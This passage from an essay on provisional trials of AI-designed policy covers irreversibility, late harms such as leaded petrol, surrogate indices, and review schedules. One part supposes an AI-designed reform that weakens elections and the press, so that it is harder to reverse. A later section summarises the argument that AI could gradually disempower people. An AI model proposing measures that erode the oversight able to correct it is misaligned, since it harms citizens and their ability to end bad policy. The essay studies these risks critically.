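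Pollution policy involves the same conflict. A government that delays cutting emissions may have to live with the accumulated pollution for a long time. If it acts early, it can't recover money spent on equipment that proves unnecessary. Saphores and Carr modelled this choice with random changes in the stock of pollution. When the uncertainty was small, the two kinds of irreversibility had opposing effects and there was no simple rule. When it was large enough, the best policy was to cut emissions immediately. Advice to avoid irreversible steps is therefore incomplete when every option includes one.

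Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the general argument that someone who expects to learn more should take a smaller irreversible step now. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the effect is well established for all-or-nothing choices when new information arrives on its own. It can fail in other cases.

The failure that matters most for pilots occurs when the irreversible step itself produces the information. Suppose the policy, if bad, costs 90 in the second period instead of 40. Adopting it everywhere now would be worth −5, so a government that expected to learn nothing would refuse it altogether. But a pilot at a tenth of full scale would be worth 1 + ½ · 60 − ½ · 9 = 26.5, so here the prospect of learning justifies more irreversible change.

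The effect can fail even when news arrives regardless. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) considered people who use a substance that may turn out to be toxic. Expecting scientific progress might make them use less of it while they wait. It might also make them use more, because they will know later exactly how far they need to cut back. In their model, the expected progress leads to earlier prevention only if

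prudence > 2 · absolute risk aversion.

Risk aversion measures how much people dislike uncertainty, and prudence measures how much uncertainty about the future makes them hold something back today. One common model of preferences assumes that people's aversion to risking a given fraction of their wealth stays the same as they get richer. In that model, the condition holds only if this aversion is fairly weak.

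Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated these exceptions. They show that several conditions that earlier writers treated as necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so the effect may hold even where those conditions fail. One supposed exception is a company that buys machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterward. If it expects to learn the price, it may buy more machines so that it can expand if the price is high. Narain and colleagues consider this consistent with the effect, because having fewer machines doesn't always leave the company more flexible. They think the remaining exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice, but their conclusion doesn't cover information that can be gained only by trying something.

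### Policies that no pilot can contain

A pilot limits harm only if the harm stays within the pilot. In 1935 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, released cane toads to control beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads didn't control the beetles, but they bred and spread across the north of the country, and cancelling the programme would not have removed them.

Suppose that a government is considering the release of another species. The benefits are the same as in the first example, but a bad release would cost the country 1,000 instead of 40. Adopting everywhere is out of the question, since its expected value is −460. If a trial on a hundredth of the land stays contained and gives a clear answer, it is worth

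0.1 + ½ · 60 − ½ · 10 = 25.1.

But if the species proves harmful, it may escape. If the chance of this is e, the trial's value falls to 25.1 − 495e, and the government would do better not to run it if e is above about 5%. Biologists might be able to estimate e, but they would have to do so before the trial. An island or a fence would make escape less likely. The government could also start with sterile animals, which would die out on their own. But sterile animals can't show how a breeding population would spread, which is the main thing the government needs to know.

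Later generations, who would bear most of such a loss, also have no vote at the review date. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, describe irreversible destruction as a severe cost that one generation imposes on others. Their example is Amazonia, a unique asset that later generations could not replace. Citizens who approve a trial that could destroy such an asset can consent only to their own share of the risk.

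Other policies can't be tested on a small scale because their effects appear only on a large one. A new rule for bank deposits might work well in one province while savers can rely on banks elsewhere, but cause a panic when every bank follows it. If a government sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, a small release would reveal little about how a large one would affect rainfall, and the particles would also drift beyond any test area. In such cases a government may learn something from laboratory work and computer models, but it has to accept most of the risk before it gets most of the information.

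Some constitutional changes are easier to undo than others. New Zealand voted in 1993 to adopt a proportional voting system, first used it in 1996, and voted in 2011 to keep it. If voters had rejected it in 2011, the country could have returned to its old voting system and repealed laws passed in the meantime, but it could not have undone fifteen years of government under the new system. Returning is much harder for a region that leaves its country for a trial period, because the country has to agree to take the region back and may no longer want to.

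Provisional adoption is least suitable for changes to the institutions that will help decide whether to keep those changes. Suppose that an AI system designs a constitutional reform that lets the government delay elections and license newspapers, and that parliament adopts it for three years. If the reform is bad, it will also have weakened the opposition that would campaign against it, the press that would report its failures and perhaps the voters' power to end it. In the example, the value of learning comes entirely from the government's ability to stop if the results are bad. A trial that could remove this ability has no quasi-option value, so parliament should exclude elections, courts and the press from any AI-designed policy that it adopts on trial.

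## Effects that appear after the review date

Suppose that every effect of the benefit formula ends when the formula does, and that parliament is free to repeal it. The trial can still fail, because parliament has to vote when the review date arrives, whether or not the important effects have appeared. For example, a three-year review would miss damage to claimants' careers that takes ten years to appear.

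The evidence on most claimants also covers less time than the trial does, because they come under the formula only when they lose their jobs. If they do so at a steady rate over the three years, the records at the review date cover an average of eighteen months per claimant, and more than two years for only a third of them.

A successful trial is no evidence against a harm of this kind. A formula whose only fault appears in the tenth year passes a three-year review as often as a formula with no fault at all. A pass can even make a late harm more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the formula works by rushing people into poor jobs. Formulas that do this pass 80% of the time, because employment rises quickly, while others pass 40% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the formula rushes people is

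0.3 · 0.8 / (0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.4) ≈ 46%.

Parliament could still repeal the formula in the tenth year, but someone would have to be looking for the damage long after the official evaluation had ended, with a comparison group that had stayed on the old rules.

### A century of leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol improved engine performance (Michigan Public, 2021). A German scientist warned of the danger in 1922 (Gnana, 2021), and leaded petrol went on sale the next year.

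Leaded gasoline soon faced a review. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924, and sales stopped while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General spent about seven months examining drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer experience might reveal chronic harm and asked for more research, but sales resumed.

Our World in Data puts the first clinical studies showing harm to people in 1969, 46 years after sales of leaded petrol began. Many countries started to phase it out in the 1970s, and in 1986 Japan became the first to ban it completely. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, 117 countries still used it in 2002. The last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021. The UN estimates that the phase-out has prevented more than 1.2 million premature deaths.

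Latency explains only part of this delay. Scientists had warned about lead from the start, and companies that made or sold the additive paid for much of the research in the following decades. The harm was also hard to see, because the conditions UNEP links to leaded fuel (heart disease, cancer, stroke and developmental delays in children) all have other causes. A parent can't tell, for example, that a child would have learned to read sooner in cleaner air.

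### Moving to Opportunity

Benefits can also appear too late for a review to detect. Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity with 4,604 poor families in public housing in five large cities. A lottery put each family in one of three groups. One group received counselling and a rent voucher that, for the first year, could be used only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received an ordinary voucher, and the comparison group received neither.

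About five years after the moves, HUD reported gains in personal safety, housing quality, and the health of adults and children, but found no effect on employment or earnings. A government that had adopted the vouchers to get people into better-paid work would have ended them at that point.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) returned to the families in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, using tax records up to 2012. The parents still earned no more than the comparison group. But among children who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery, those whose families were offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties. Only 48% of those families used it, so the estimated gain for children who moved was $3,477 a year, or 31% of the comparison group's average earnings. The younger children were also more likely to go to college.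 Children aged 13 to 18 gained nothing and may have lost slightly, perhaps because the move disrupted their friendships.

The result depends heavily on whose earnings an evaluator measures, and when.

| Earnings measured | Effect of the restricted voucher offer, per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, 2008–2012 | −$354 | $622 |
| All children together, at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |
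| Children under 13 at the start, at ages 16–21 | −$31 | $230 |
| Children under 13 at the start, at 24 or older, in 2008 | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| Children under 13 at the start, at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |

Only the last estimate is clearly different from zero. At a five-year review, the average child in the younger group was about 13. The official final evaluation, which used data from 2008 and 2009, also found no economic benefit for children. Some of the younger group had reached 24 by then, but there were only 552 observations of their earnings, too few to distinguish a large gain from chance.

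Searching an experiment for any group that benefited can easily produce a false result. Chetty and colleagues looked at young children because a separate study of more than five million families had suggested that the years a child spends in a better area matter. They also used a computer to reassign the vouchers at random 5,000 times, and fewer than 1% of these simulated lotteries produced such a strong pattern in any of the main groups. They can't tell how much of the benefit came from spending more years in a better area and how much from young children adapting more easily, because children who move younger also spend more years there.

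Researchers could discover this because they could link the families to tax records and the original lottery groups remained distinct. In Mexico's PROGRESA, by contrast, the comparison group joined the programme after about two years.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

A parliament that can't wait twenty years can try to use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts a later effect that matters. Doctors use the size of a tumour to predict survival, for example. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction:

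1. Run the trial and record early outcomes for people on the new policy and the old one.
2. Find older records on other people that contain the same early outcomes and the final outcome.
3. Use the older records to work out how the early outcomes predict the final one. This prediction is the surrogate index.
4. Calculate the index for everyone in the trial and compare the two groups.

If s stands for a person's early outcomes and x for her characteristics before the trial,

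index(s, x) = average final outcome in the older records among people with the same s and x

long-term effect = average index under the new policy − average index under the old policy.

Suppose that after three years the benefit formula has raised the share of people in work by three percentage points but lowered the share in jobs that provide training by six. In older records, having any job at this stage goes with earning 4,000 a year more in the tenth year, and training goes with a further 3,000. The predicted effect on yearly earnings is

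0.03 · 4,000 − 0.06 · 3,000 = −60.

The formula would pass a test based on employment alone, while the index gives a warning seven years before the loss appears.

The method needs three assumptions. First, the groups in the trial must not differ systematically at the start, which a lottery ensures. Second, surrogacy requires that, once we know someone's early outcomes and characteristics, knowing which policy they were on would not improve the prediction of their final outcome. In particular, the policy must affect the final outcome only through the early outcomes. Third, comparability requires that early outcomes predict the final outcome in the trial as they do in the older records. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a training programme in Guatemala whose evaluators take the link between early and later employment from Mexican records.

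Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a lottery gave 4,405 people access to the programme and denied it to 1,040. Staff there encouraged people to take any job they could find, much as the benefit formula might. Over nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the final Riverside outcomes and tried to predict them from records on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites.

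| Early data used | Average effect so far | Prediction from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

A government that assumed the effect after 18 months would last would have expected nearly twice the true benefit, while the index's estimate was almost exactly right. This is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The nine-year average includes the first 18 months, which account for about two of the 6.4 points. The surrogates were mostly earlier measurements of employment and earnings, and all the sites ran the same programme in the same state. Three months of data gave a bad prediction, and the researchers could confirm that 18 months were enough only because they had all nine years of data.

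*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, predictions of a treatment's effect on revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on the revenue realised over 18 months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a simpler method in the technology industry, which is to multiply the short-run effect by a conversion factor. Companies can run many similar experiments and wait to see which predictions come true, but a government trying a new kind of policy has little evidence on which to base either method.

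### When the surrogate improves and people die

After a heart attack, some patients' hearts produce extra beats, which can develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives, as seemed reasonable to expect. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped this comparison after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that a follow-up trial of another drug ended in 1992, also because of higher mortality.

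The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they could also cause fatal disturbances. Surrogacy therefore failed because the drugs also affected deaths in a second way. A surrogate index built from the records of untreated patients would have predicted fewer deaths. Doctors discovered the harm quickly because the deaths came within months and the trial counted them. If the deaths had taken ten years to appear, the drugs would have looked successful in a short trial.

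Surrogates can mislead even when a policy affects the long-term outcome only through them. Suppose that healthy people tend to find work quickly and to earn more ten years later, and that the older records don't include health. The index will attribute the benefits of good health to early employment. If the formula then gets unhealthy people into work quickly, the index will overstate what they gain. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden influences can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a company's customers become more engaged at first but fewer of them stay. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for these cases.

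Checking surrogacy requires knowing how the policy could affect the final outcome and whether the early measurements cover every route. The trial can't settle this. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions together have no testable implications when the trial lacks the final outcome. Economists can plausibly list the ways a training course affects someone's career, but nobody can do this with any confidence for a formula with hundreds of interacting variables. Such a formula might, for example, lead people to move away from relatives whose help they will need years later.

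Using more surrogates helps because they cover more of the routes from the policy to the later outcome, and it also makes the index harder to game. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which gets people to click without making them want the product. Adding the time people spend on the website to the index would reveal some of the difference between clicks and interest in the product.

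Parliament could also ask how wrong the prediction might be. If the other two assumptions hold and the formula can change yearly earnings through unmeasured routes by at most c in either direction, the index is wrong by at most c. With a predicted loss of 60 and a c of 200, the true effect lies between a loss of 260 and a gain of 140. But someone has to justify the 200, which again requires some understanding of the formula. In Riverside, the researchers calculated that, without assuming surrogacy at all, they could have concluded from 18 months of data only that the effect was between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4.

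Understanding can mislead people too, since the doctors' theory about extra beats was plausible but wrong. The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports Bennett Holman's reply that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the episode, so it is not enough to support Howick's conclusion. Even if Howick is right, the surrogate index has the same problem, because it uses statistics to estimate the early effects but relies on a claim about mechanism to infer the late ones from them.

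### Collingridge's dilemma

Parliament could wait for the final outcome instead of predicting it, but repeal becomes harder in the meantime. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". People can't foresee a technology's social effects while it is new, and by the time they can see them, the technology is often too deeply embedded in society to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this loss of control to the groups that have gathered around the technology and want it to continue.

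A simple model applies the dilemma to review dates. Suppose that a harm is equally likely to appear at any time in the first ten years, and that the chance that parliament can still repeal the policy falls steadily from 100% at the start to zero after ten years. The probability that a single review after t years will both reveal the harm and lead to repeal is

(t/10) · (1 − t/10).

The chance that a review finds the harm while parliament can still act is highest after five years, when it is only 25%. An earlier review will probably miss the harm, and a later one will probably come too late for parliament to act.

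Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could still correct after discovering a mistake, rather than rely on better predictions. For the benefit formula, his argument supports keeping the old system ready and signing short contracts well beyond the first review. If the chance of repeal fell half as fast in the model, to 50% after ten years, the best single review would succeed 50% of the time.

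### Harms without a date

Some effects may build up so gradually that there is never a clear failure for a review to find. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies in this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work and thought. If AI replaces much of that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to represent its citizens. Losses in one area then spread to others, as companies use their economic power to shape policy and gain more economic power. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

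Ordinary measurements might improve throughout. Kulveit and colleagues expect that rapid growth could mask people's declining share of economic power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions with no single defining event.

Separate trials are badly suited to this kind of harm. If each of 50 policies moves 1% of the remaining public decisions from people to AI systems, people will keep 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the decisions they started with. No parliament would reject a successful benefit formula over a loss of 1%. A comparison group wouldn't help much, because a weaker democracy also affects the people on the old rules.

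The argument is a forecast from incentives, and parts of it are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they often assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Progress might be interrupted if people who lost their incomes went on strike or elected governments that restricted AI. American pensioners also show that a group can keep its political influence after it stops working, although they live in a state that still depends on other people's labour.

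Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A steady fall would be a warning sign, but labour's share is another surrogate, and nobody knows how well it predicts political influence. They call for attempts to measure disempowerment directly and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Parliament could at least review all its AI-designed policies together every few years, checking how many decisions officials still make themselves and whether the government could still run each service without the AI system.

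### Longer trials, later reviews and money held back

The table uses the same model to give a rough comparison of review schedules. Each figure is the chance that parliament discovers a late harm and can still end the policy.

| Reviews | Repeal becomes impossible after ten years | Chance of repeal falls half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after 3 years | 21% | 26% |
| Once, after 5 years | 25% | 38% |
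| Once, after 10 years | 0% | 50% |
| After 3 and 7 years | 33% | 52% |
| Every year | 45% | 73% |

A longer trial helps only if the policy stays easy to repeal, and it delays a good policy for everyone outside the trial. Even ten years would have been too short to show the later effects of Moving to Opportunity.

Several reviews are better than one, and each can measure different effects. Parliament might judge the benefit formula on employment and rent arrears after three years, on earnings and health after seven, and on how claimants' children are doing after fifteen. The formula should expire at each date unless parliament renews it. Yearly votes do best in the model, but they would make it hard for claimants to plan, and most would take place before there was anything new to learn. Someone also has to decide which late effects to look for, and general knowledge helps with this, since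 economists know that a first job can affect a career even if they can't explain the formula.

Between reviews, the evaluator should keep following both groups. This can be cheap if the law lets her link the trial's participants to tax and health records for decades, with strict limits on who may see them. If she finds serious harm, the law should require parliament to vote within a few months. Otherwise, her report may have no more effect than the early warnings about lead. Monitoring is much weaker when a policy affects everyone. Drivers and non-drivers both breathed lead from petrol, so researchers had to compare different places and periods.

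A government can also hold money back against late harm. Many countries already make mining companies set aside money to restore the land. The supplier of the formula could similarly pay a deposit and get it back after fifteen years if no serious harm had appeared. To cover claims of 100 million at that point, with interest at 3% above inflation, it would have to deposit

100 / 1.03¹⁵ ≈ 64 million.

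Unlike a three-year target, the deposit would give the supplier a reason to care about the years after the first vote, but it would also exclude smaller suppliers. Insurance would be cheaper if claims were unlikely, but an insurer would have to estimate the odds of a claim for a formula that nobody understands.

Individual claimants could rarely prove that the formula had damaged their careers, but a lottery lets the evaluator estimate the average loss. If people on the formula earn 300 a year less than the comparison group, the fund could pay each of them that amount. Some would receive money despite losing nothing, and others would receive far less than they had lost. The fund would do even less for a child harmed by something like lead, because the child would be an adult before anyone had established what harm to compensate.
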